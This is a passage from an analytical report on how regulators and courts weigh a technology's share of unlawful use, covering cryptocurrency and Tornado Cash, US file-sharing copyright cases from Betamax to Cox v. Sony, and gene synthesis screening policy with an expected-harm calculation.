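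The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a harder line on cryptocurrency in 2017 and 2018, as the illicit share of use was falling. In March 2017 it refused to let a bitcoin fund trade on a stock exchange, and it refused several more the next year. In July 2017 it warned that companies selling new digital tokens to raise money might be selling unregistered securities, and in December its chairman cautioned the public about the whole market. The SEC was worried about inexperienced buyers, in a year when bitcoin's price rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000, though its policy could also be said to have moved with total illicit use, which was near its peak in April 2017.

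China went furthest in restricting cryptocurrency. It banned fundraising through new tokens and closed its exchanges in September 2017, and in September 2021 ten agencies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. The authorities cited fraud, money laundering, gambling and threats to financial order. Worldwide figures for the share or value of unlawful use do little to explain this decision, because China limits how much money people may take abroad. Bitcoin offers a way round that limit, so some trading that was lawful elsewhere was unlawful there. China also had a large mining industry to enforce the ban against. Makarov and Schoar estimate that 60% to 80% of bitcoin mining, the computing work that keeps the ledger running, took place in the country between 2015 and April 2020. Miners are easy for a government to find because they need warehouses and a great deal of electricity.

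In the United States the mood turned in November 2022, when the exchange FTX went bankrupt and its customers found that their money was gone. The collapse didn't raise the measured illicit share at the time, because Chainalysis added $8.7 billion of creditors' claims to its 2022 total only after a jury convicted the company's founder of fraud a year later. Before the verdict, in June 2023, the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges. It accused Binance of mishandling customers' money, among other things, but its case against Coinbase was mainly that the company had never registered. If the SEC was right, much of the ordinary trading that the tracing firms count as lawful was unlawful too, and a court ruling could have suddenly multiplied the illicit share.

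TRM's share fits this period, but probably by coincidence. It peaked at 2.4% in 2023, the year of the lawsuits, and had fallen to 1.3% by 2024, before the government relented. By TRM's figures, however, the absolute amount had been falling since 2021, and the share dropped in 2024 largely because a rising market increased the denominator.

Other events explain the reversal better. A court forced the first step by ruling in 2023 that the SEC had no good reason to refuse a bitcoin fund, and the agency approved several in January 2024. Donald Trump, who had courted the industry's donations, then won the election, and his family has profited from its own token, as Long (2026) reports. Under new leadership, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance in May. In July, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for stablecoins, tokens whose value is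 tied to a currency such as the dollar.

Illicit receipts that year reached $154 billion by Chainalysis's count, a record and 162% more than the year before. The government loosened its policy in the same months, but the illicit share hardly moved. Chainalysis had it slightly up but still below 1% (Garcia, 2026), and TRM had it slightly down. Garcia's *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* also reports that stablecoins, which Congress has endorsed, carried 84% of the illicit volume. That figure does not measure how much stablecoin use is criminal, and most lawful crypto payments use stablecoins too. Stablecoins also have an issuer that can freeze them, which bitcoin does not.

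The friendly policy continued into 2026. The national cyber strategy released in March lists cryptocurrency among the technologies in which the country should stay ahead, according to Akin's *White House Releases National Cyber Strategy and Accompanying EO Targeting Transnational Cybercrime* (2026). By January the industry had nearly $200 million to spend on the midterm elections (Fortune, 2026), and a Senate committee had approved a version of the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on cryptocurrency markets. Trump hosted industry leaders in August and hoped to sign the bill by September, according to Revell's *Trump crypto meeting signals US 'not going to slow down'* (2026).

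That month the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) also included "distributed ledger technologies and digital assets" in its list of critical technologies, as an entry under cybersecurity rather than one of the 14 main areas. This is weak evidence that the government's attitude had changed, because the Biden administration's 2022 list also included digital assets, and the Treasury sanctioned a cryptocurrency service that year.

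Under the dating rule used for drones, the American window for owning bitcoin opened in January 2009, tightened for exchanges after 4.2 years and was still open in December 2026, so it has lasted at least 17.9 years. China's window closed after 12.7 years, or after 8.7 if the closure of the exchanges counts as the end. The GENIUS Act is hard to classify because it counts as a closing under the rule, yet much of the industry lobbied for it. It allows only approved companies to issue stablecoins from January 2027 at the latest.

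### Tornado Cash

The 2022 sanctions targeted Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes coins. A user deposits a fixed amount and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. Because many people use the same pool, an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. Thieves use it to hide the source of stolen coins, and other people use it so that everyone they pay can't see the rest of their savings. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without revealing who he was.

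On 8 August 2022 the Treasury barred Americans from using the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. That was roughly the total that had ever passed through the program, which would make the illicit share about 100%. The tracing firm Elliptic identified at least $1.54 billion in criminal proceeds, or about 22%, and other analysts put the share nearer 30%. At those shares, lawful use was two to four times as large as unlawful use.

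Tornado Cash is the best evidence from cryptocurrency for the ratio hypothesis. In the same year, one government left bitcoin and Ethereum alone and banned a service whose illicit share was dozens of times higher. But lawful use of the service still outweighed unlawful use, so the hypothesis ranks the cases correctly but sets the threshold for a ban too high. Elliptic's figure of 22% is almost the same as the 23% that Foley and colleagues found for bitcoin up to 2017, although they counted suspected criminals and Elliptic counted only identified ones. The Treasury's announcement stressed that hackers working for North Korea had put more than $455 million through the program, and stolen money that may pay for nuclear weapons is a greater concern than the same sum in drug sales.

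Six users sued with funding from Coinbase. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. Sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that code nobody owns or can alter is not property. It did not weigh lawful use against unlawful use. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The code had kept running while they were in force because no one could switch it off.

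Authorities could reach Tornado Cash's developers more easily than the software itself. A Dutch court jailed one developer, Alexey Pertsev, for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of laundering and evading sanctions. In the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*, opponents of the CLARITY Act complain that the bill leaves the "Tornado Cash loophole" open, letting some of the worst mixers escape American sanctions.

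## How courts have weighed the share of unlawful use: file sharing

American judges have argued openly over whether a technology's lawful use outweighs its unlawful use, in copyright cases that began with video recorders in the 1970s and reached internet providers in 2026. Regulators of drones and cryptocurrency mostly avoided arguing this openly. The judges had surveys and random samples, but they never named a share of unlawful use at which a product becomes illegal.

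These cases concern companies that supply copying tools. A user who copies a song without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The supplier has usually copied nothing, so the copyright owner has to show that it is liable for what its customers did. The owner can argue contributory infringement, which means helping others to infringe, or vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement while declining to use a power to stop it.

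### Video recorders

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony to stop the manufacture and sale of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, according to the Cato Institute essay *Nice Questions Unanswered*. Shops stocked few pre-recorded tapes then, so people bought the machine to record television, nearly all of which was under copyright.

In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reported surveys that each side had made of several hundred owners of Sony's Betamax video recorder in 1978. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine for "time-shifting", which means recording a programme to watch later, at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded something they would otherwise have missed. Both surveys also found many people building up libraries of tapes, which was harder to defend.

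Sony also showed that some copyright owners didn't mind home taping. Sport made up 7.3% of recordings, and officials of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached three million families a day, called home taping a service to families.

The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not responsible for buyers who misuse it. The Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". To apply the test, a judge decides which of the product's uses are lawful and whether those uses are significant now or plausibly could be. The Court declined to say how much lawful use is enough, because time-shifting met the standard under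 any interpretation.

The Court allowed time-shifting partly because it classed the practice as fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. If only recordings that copyright owners had agreed to were lawful, the lawful share was about 9%. With time-shifting counted as fair use, most taping was lawful. Viewers' habits were the same either way, so the unlawful share depended as much on a legal ruling as on a count of recordings, as it did for cryptocurrency exchanges that had never registered.

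### A sample of 1,150 songs

Napster, which launched in June 1999, let people copy music directly from one another's computers, but its own servers held the index of who had which songs. Eighteen record companies sued on 6 December, and Napster invoked the Betamax test.

The record companies hired Ingram Olkin, a Stanford statistician, to take a random sample of 1,150 files from about 574,000 that people were downloading. According to the trial judge's ruling in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (Patel, 2000), copyright holders owned or administered 1,002 of the sampled files, or 87.1%, and another 3.2% were probably copyrighted too. Only three files, or 0.26%, were clearly offered without objection. Olkin could not classify the remaining 9.4%. Depending on how one counts those, Napster carried between roughly nine and 380 unlawful files for every lawful one.

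Napster said that it also helped new artists find an audience, but its list of new artists included established stars such as Britney Spears and Nirvana. With those stars removed from the list, 14 of the 1,150 files were by new artists.

In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit mostly upheld Patel's ruling but did not base its decision on the 87% figure. It faulted Patel for considering only how people used Napster at the time, because the Betamax test also covers potential uses. Napster lost because it could have used its index to identify and block particular infringing files but had not done so. The ruling gave later file-sharing companies an obvious reason to do without an index.

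### What the balance is supposed to include

Richard Posner, an appeals judge in Chicago known for applying economics to law, gave the ratio of lawful to unlawful use more weight than most judges did. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), he upheld an order shutting down Aimster, a service for swapping files over instant messaging. He held that a court needs "some estimate of the respective magnitudes" of lawful and unlawful use. But it need not weigh costs against benefits until the supplier has shown that substantial lawful uses exist or are likely. Aimster had shown no such uses, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003) notes. It had also encrypted its users' traffic and then claimed not to know what they were sending, which Posner treated as wilful blindness.

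Posner also asked what it would cost to prevent the infringement. If a service has substantial unlawful uses as well as lawful ones, the supplier can avoid liability only by showing that reducing the unlawful uses would be disproportionately expensive. Suppose 60% of the traffic on each of two services is unlawful. One could remove most of it with a cheap filter, and the other could do so only by reading everybody's private messages. Under Posner's approach, the first would be liable and the second probably would not.

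Posner also distrusted measurements of use taken at a single point in time. Video recorders came to be used mainly for watching bought or rented films, a business that enriched the studios that had tried to stop the Betamax. In 1984 the industry was still unsure how big that market would be, and the surveys of 1978 could hardly have shown it.

### Grokster's tenth

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that needed no central index. In 2003 a trial judge ruled that distributing it was lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first time a file-sharing company had won with the Betamax defence. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the judge, reasoning that companies without an index could not know which files their users were copying. Film studios and record companies took the case, MGM v. Grokster, to the Supreme Court.

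Olkin had sampled these files as well, and the studios put the copyrighted share at nearly 90%. The companies disputed the figure, and the justices noted in their opinion (on FindLaw) that it described the files available, not the files people downloaded. But the companies conceded that most downloads were unlawful, and people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues thought that Grokster passed the Betamax test. Breyer's opinion in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005) starts from Olkin's breakdown, in which 75% of the files were infringing and another 15% probably were. The remaining 10% or so was similar to the share of Betamax recordings, about 9%, that were of programmes whose owners consented. Breyer reasoned that if 9% was substantial in 1984, 10% should be substantial in 2005. He conceded that 10%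 might not be enough if it could never grow, but he expected lawful sharing of films, software and podcasts to spread. On his reading, the law protects a product unless people will use it "almost exclusively" to infringe. He feared that a stricter test would leave inventors guessing how a court would later weigh their customers' behaviour, and at risk of damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work.

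In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also joined by two colleagues, rejected the comparison. Olkin had said only that he lacked the information to classify a tenth of the files, not that they were lawful. League officials in the Betamax case had testified under oath that they allowed taping, whereas Grokster's evidence was mostly anecdotal and some of it was second-hand. One film archivist declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through Grokster, then admitted that he did not understand what Grokster was. The plaintiffs in the Betamax case, Universal and Disney, owned well under 10% of television programming, so a ban would have overridden the wishes of many other owners. MGM and its fellow plaintiffs controlled at least 70% of what people were sharing.

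Ginsburg's statistical argument is stronger. In Napster, Olkin also left nearly a tenth of the files unclassified, and he could confirm only 0.26% as lawful. The 9% figure also understates how much Betamax use was lawful, because the Court separately held that unauthorised time-shifting was fair use. Breyer's argument about future use is stronger, since the 1984 test uses the word "capable".

They also disagreed about whether to consider the number of lawful uses or their share of all uses. If people shared a billion files a month and a tenth were lawful, that would be 100 million lawful copies, more than most legitimate businesses handle. Ginsburg answered that even a large number of lawful copies may be small compared with the total. Her reasoning is the opposite of the political logic described at the start of this report, in which the number of lawful users protects a technology.

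### Why the Court chose intent

The studios asked for something close to a numerical rule, under which a product that people use "principally" to infringe would lose its protection. Justice David Souter's majority opinion left the Betamax test as it was and instead held that a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The Court probably chose this ground because the justices were divided over the tenth. Three thought that Grokster passed the Betamax test, three doubted it, and three took no position, but all nine agreed about intent.

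Both companies left plenty of evidence of intent. StreamCast designed advertisements for people who would need a new service once the courts shut Napster down, and its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. Grokster's newsletter promoted access to popular copyrighted songs. Neither company tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as use increased.

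Under Souter's opinion, knowing that customers infringe is not enough for liability, and neither is failing to install a filter without other evidence of intent. Two companies could therefore distribute the same software to users who infringe at the same rate, and only the company that courted infringers would be liable. The share of unlawful use still counted as evidence, because it helped to show what the defendants were selling.

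### How long it lasted

The record companies' suit of December 1999 was a clear warning, but it did not end the period of forbearance, because a lawsuit binds nobody until a judge rules. Judge Patel ordered Napster to stop in July 2000, but the appeals court suspended the order two days later. A narrower order in March 2001 made Napster block the songs that the companies identified. The filters let some of those songs through, and Napster switched off its service that July.

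| Scope | Opening | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, to the first suit | June 1999, launch | December 1999 | 0.5 years |
| Napster, to its closing | June 1999, launch | July 2001, shutdown | 2.1 years |
| Software from companies that court infringers | June 1999, Napster's launch | June 2005, Grokster ruling | 6.1 years |
| BitTorrent protocol | July 2001, release | still open in December 2026 | at least 25.4 years |
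| Home video recorders | 1975, first Betamax | still open in December 2026 | at least 50 years |

Grokster closed in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million. LimeWire, a rival, operated until a court shut it down in October 2010. If the window ended when the last big company shut down, it lasted 11.4 years.

### BitTorrent

BitTorrent is a protocol, a published set of rules for moving files between computers, that the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001. It cuts a file into pieces, and each person who downloads some pieces passes them on to others. A small "torrent" file lists the pieces. Participants originally found one another through a server called a tracker, but later versions can work without one.

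By every public measurement, BitTorrent's unlawful share is very large. In early 2010, Sauhard Sahi and Edward Felten of Princeton sampled 1,021 files from the version that works without trackers. They judged ten, or 1%, to be probably lawful, including two copies of the free operating system Linux. All 476 films and television programmes in the sample were probably infringing.

A year later the monitoring firm Envisional, working for the film and television company NBC Universal, estimated that BitTorrent carried 17.9% of all internet traffic. It found that 63.7% of the material on the largest tracker was copyrighted and unauthorised, which implies that infringing BitTorrent transfers made up 11.4% of internet traffic. Most of the gap between 99% and 64% comes from pornography, which was over a third of Envisional's total. Envisional left it out of the infringing share because its copyright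 status was hard to establish, while the Princeton pair counted nearly all the pornography they found as infringing.

Both studies counted only publicly listed files, so they missed private uses. Facebook, for example, used BitTorrent to send new code to its servers, and games companies used it to deliver updates. Still, among public files there is no sign of the growth in lawful sharing that Breyer had expected five years earlier. Lawful films, podcasts and software spread mostly in other ways.

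BitTorrent is legal. It runs without a central operator, so there is no company to order to stop, and its creator, Bram Cohen, had not advertised it for piracy. In 2005 his company agreed with the film studios to remove links to pirated films from its search engine. Businesses that indexed torrent files were easier targets because they had owners, addresses and advertising income, and their owners had often made incriminating statements. TorrentSpy lost a judgment of about $111 million in 2008. A Swedish court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay in 2009, though the site kept coming back online. The Ninth Circuit applied the Grokster rule to isoHunt in 2013, and isoHunt closed that October under a $110 million settlement. Prosecutors later took the same approach to Tornado Cash, charging its developers when they could not shut down the code.

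This result fits the ratio hypothesis poorly, because a technology whose public use is perhaps 99% unlawful has outlasted Napster by a quarter of a century.

### Who started it

Copyright owners, not regulators, brought the cases against Sony, Napster, Aimster and Grokster, and the law let them sue without anyone's permission. The losses from music piracy fell on a few large companies with lawyers on staff, which went to court six months after Napster appeared. Parson's point that harms usually arrive late and spread across everybody therefore does not fit music piracy. The companies also paid for the measurements, which helps explain why file sharing has a documented illicit share and drones do not.

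The industry went after suppliers because suing users one at a time is "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem", as the law professor Randal Picker put it in a phrase Posner quotes. It also sued thousands of users from September 2003. Breyer cites surveys in which the number of Americans downloading files fell from about 35 million to 23 million in the following year, though cheap lawful music shops were opening at the same time.

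The entertainment industry had less success in Congress. In June 2004 Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy introduced the INDUCE bill, which would have made it unlawful to "intentionally induce" infringement and let a court infer intent from all the circumstances, including whether the business depended on infringement. Electronics makers and internet companies objected that this could catch ordinary products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, illustrated the point by drafting a mock lawsuit against Apple over the iPod. The bill died that October without a committee vote. Eight months later the Supreme Court gave the entertainment industry much of what it wanted by adopting a narrower inducement rule in Grokster.

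Prosecutors took the lead against Megaupload, a Hong Kong company that stored files its users uploaded. On 19 January 2012 American authorities seized its web addresses and unsealed criminal charges, and police in New Zealand raided the home of its founder, Kim Dotcom. The American prosecutors alleged that the site had cost copyright owners more than $500 million. They acted without the new powers proposed in two anti-piracy bills, which congressional leaders shelved after thousands of websites went dark in protest the day before the raid. Customers who had stored lawful files on the site lost access to them, among them an Ohio man who filmed school sports for a living and spent years asking a court to return his videos. Dotcom, who denies wrongdoing, was still fighting extradition more than 13 years later.

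### Cox v. Sony

By then the music companies had turned to internet providers. Sony and others sued Cox, a large American provider, after the monitoring firm MarkMonitor sent it more than 163,000 notices of infringement by its customers. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders connected to protect its income while cutting off people who didn't pay their bills, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious infringement and ordered a new calculation of damages, but upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

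The Supreme Court heard the case on 1 December 2025 and ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, 2026). Cox had done neither, since it had not encouraged infringement and internet access plainly has substantial lawful uses (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). The Betamax test therefore now matters mainly for services with hardly any lawful use.

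Seven justices joined the opinion. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed only that Cox should win (Schmitz, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2026). Sotomayor wanted to keep the older rule that a company can be liable for contributing materially to infringement it knows about. The intellectual property lawyers' association AIPLA had urged the Court to do so in a brief (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

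The majority's rule is hard to reconcile with Posner's demand that suppliers justify the cost of doing nothing, or with the Ninth Circuit's reason for shutting down Napster, which was that the company knew of infringing files and didn't block them. Napster would probably still lose today, because it described itself as "pushing demand" for pirated music in an internal document quoted in Patel's ruling.

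## Judging a technology whose misuse is rare but could be catastrophic: gene synthesis

Copyright infringement is common enough that the judges had samples to argue over, but almost no misuse of synthetic DNA is on record. Even so, the United States and the European Union have both been moving from voluntary checks towards compulsory ones.

### What the companies sell and check

A gene synthesis company makes DNA to order. The customer sends a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company builds the molecule chemically and ships it. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). They use the DNA to develop vaccines, tests and medicines. Some laboratories instead buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises.

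Gene synthesis is dual-use because a skilled laboratory can build some viruses from their published sequences. A team at Stony Brook, New York, showed this in 2002 by making poliovirus without starting from live virus. One of the scientists described the work as a warning (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

Screening means checking both the order and the customer. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. A match proves little by itself, since a vaccine laboratory has good reason to order part of a pathogen. An expert therefore reviews the match and asks what the DNA is for. The supplier also checks that the customer and institution exist, that the stated purpose fits the customer's work and that neither is on a sanctions list. It then ships the order, asks for more evidence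 or refuses. If doubts remain, it can contact the FBI. Mehta and Hopkins call synthesis the key choke point for biological weapons because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material.

### How little anyone has counted

For gene synthesis, the illicit share would be malicious orders divided by all orders. No government publishes a count of malicious orders, and there is no publicly documented attack using DNA from a commercial supplier. The best-known deceptive orders came from people testing the suppliers.

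Suppliers do not routinely publish the share of orders that they flag or refuse. Such figures would be hard to compare, because companies have used different databases and different rules for what counts as a match. Most flagged orders are lawful, so the share flagged would reflect how sensitive the software is more than how many customers mean harm. The share refused would be a better measure of harmful intent, but it would include customers who merely failed to produce their paperwork and miss any malicious order that a supplier accepted. Suppliers have also been reluctant to report customers to the police, according to Epstein and colleagues, because they depend on customers' trust and handle their intellectual property.

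It isn't clear how many suppliers screen. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found widespread compliance with the voluntary American guidance. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Both findings can be true, because the institute studied a smaller and better organised group of companies, and a supplier may screen without advertising it. But in an audit published in 2024, most of the suppliers tested shipped an order they should have stopped.

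The illicit share of gene synthesis is probably tiny, but nobody can say how tiny. The public record is as consistent with zero as with one in a million.

### From a press test to a funding condition

In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome, which arrived at a house in London. Scientists had advised the reporter on making the order harmless. The story showed that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation, which they wanted in place before anything bad happened.

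In December 2006 the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory common standards for screening DNA orders, and federal research money only for buyers who used compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator. The guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in October 2010, asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check every customer and every sequence. Some in the industry complained that this standard was lower than the one they already met.

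A review of the guidance began in 2018, lapsed, and started again in 2020. The revised version of October 2023 remained voluntary but extended coverage to RNA, single-stranded DNA and shorter sequences. It also advised resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers and the laboratories that use the DNA.

President Biden's order on artificial intelligence, signed the same month, added a penalty. Under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that attested to screening. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows the department writing this condition into contracts. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, more than 18 years after the advisers had proposed it.

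Nine days after that date, President Trump, who had already revoked Biden's order, signed his own. It gave officials 90 days to revise the framework or replace it with something stricter. It also aimed to cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and still covers only federally funded buyers.

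Within that scope the policy is much tougher. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers will no longer certify their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Approved suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, so the policy may eventually produce the first official figures on suspicious orders. Researchers who buy elsewhere could lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The rules take full effect in October 2027.

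### Bills, and rules abroad

Only Congress can readily extend the requirement to everyone. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, a House bill of April 2025, dealt with technical standards. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first bipartisan bill that would require private suppliers to screen. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced bills.

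Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The count is a fair measure of attention, but it is generous because a congresswoman's letter counts as much as an executive order, and none of the 18 actions required a privately funded laboratory to do anything.

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen its orders, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. A New Zealand bill that would also make screening compulsory has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

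Under the dating rule used for drones, the American window opened with the advisers' report in December 2006 and has lasted about 20 years. The 2024 framework was arguably a first, short-lived tightening. The 2026 policy will close the window for suppliers to federally funded laboratories, because a government list that can exclude a company works as a licence. The window remains open for sales to privately funded buyers.

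### Expected harm

An illicit share counts misuses without asking what each one costs. Expected harm includes the cost:

expected harm = number of uses × illicit share × harm per misuse

Both rows of this table use invented figures. The first describes a technology that attracts petty fraud, and the second describes gene synthesis.

| | Uses | Illicit share | Harm per misuse | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
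| Petty fraud | 10 million | 1% | $100 | $10 million |
| Gene synthesis | 100,000 orders | one in a million | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

The expected harm from gene synthesis is ten thousand times higher than that from the fraud-prone technology, even though the illicit share of its use is ten thousand times lower. A trillion dollars is a plausible figure for a pandemic's damage, since covid cost the world economy several times that.

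The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a customer means harm multiplied by the chance that the plan then works. It would be right, for example, if one order in 100,000 were malicious and one malicious order in ten ended in disaster. Someone who thinks biology is too hard for amateurs will put the chance of success far lower.

With these figures, the expected number of disasters in 100,000 orders is 0.1, and the chance of none is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90%. A regulator reviewing those orders would therefore most likely find no disasters, even though the expected harm was $100 billion. That record would also be weak evidence of safety. If the true risk were three in 100,000 per order, thirty times the assumed figure, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no disaster. Ruling out a risk above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million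 orders without a disaster.

Pressure for rules could therefore grow without any misuse to point to, because people's estimates of each term in the formula could still rise. The trade grew, which raised the number of uses. In 2018 a Canadian team reported making a relative of the smallpox virus from synthetic DNA, which many experts had thought infeasible. This raised the apparent chance that a malicious order would succeed, as did worry about biological risk from AI models. Covid then gave everybody a sense of the harm. Mehta and Hopkins also mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents found near Las Vegas, which led to calls for tighter controls on Chinese suppliers in particular.

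The formula explains the timing less well. Much of the case for compulsory screening was available in 2006, and the expected harm cannot have been negligible for the next 15 years and then suddenly large. Another change was that the industry came to want a rule, whereas drone makers and file-sharing companies never asked to be regulated in this way. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) explains that companies pay for screening and that rivals can undercut them by skipping it. Makers of synthetic DNA signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

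### Are the probabilities just guesses?

The expected harm depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster. If that chance is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the expected harm falls from $100 billion to $100 million. Some sceptics argue that novices still can't build a pathogen because they lack tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people cannot pick up from written instructions. The sceptics may be right, but the absence of recorded crimes is not enough to show whether they are.

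The best reply is that a regulator doesn't need the exact probability of disaster, only whether it is high enough for a rule to pay for itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that screening costs $10 an order and prevents half of all disasters, each of which would cost $1 trillion. Screening is worth doing if half the chance that an order leads to disaster, multiplied by $1 trillion, is more than $10, which means a chance above one in 50 billion. Most people who have thought about the question would put the chance higher.

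However, anyone who can imagine a trillion-dollar disaster can use this reply to justify a $10 charge on nearly any technology, and a large enough imagined harm will justify a ban. The argument is stronger for gene synthesis because scientists have demonstrated the dangerous step in the laboratory, and the remedy is a check that still lets nearly all customers buy. If the remedy were more burdensome or the harm purely conjectural, the argument would depend much more on the guess.

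Supporters of mandatory screening also cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect broadly similar results in the United States. Any such figure must depend on an estimate of how likely an attack is, so it can't answer the complaint that these estimates are guesses. But it does suggest that the case for mandatory screening holds even with less alarming numbers than those in the table.

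### Who pays, and where the orders go

Most of the cost of screening is expert labor. Software can find a match, but an expert has to work out what it means, and the price of DNA has fallen while experts' salaries have not. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the human check with an automatic comparison against a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. Critics said this would be less effective than what many firms already did, and the companies dropped the proposal within months. By 2020, companies and researchers were telling the government that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of short strands.

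A fixed cost like this is hardest on small suppliers, and Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that a mandate could entrench the large ones. Two non-commercial projects now offer free screening software, which reduces the cost but does not cover the expert's salary. Mehta and Hopkins also propose that small suppliers buy screening from independent services that meet a public standard.

In a China Science Daily report on the November policy (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but expects it to add greatly to the work of institutions' biosafety officers. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to do its part in time. The added work will be harder for a small laboratory with no biosafety staff to spare than for a large university, and suppliers could be left waiting for approval if NIST is underfunded.

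The remaining objection is that a national rule will send orders abroad. But the United States accounts for some 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so suppliers anywhere that want those customers would have to comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would help American companies, because rivals that refused to screen would lose the largest market. Mehta and Hopkins think this effect could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

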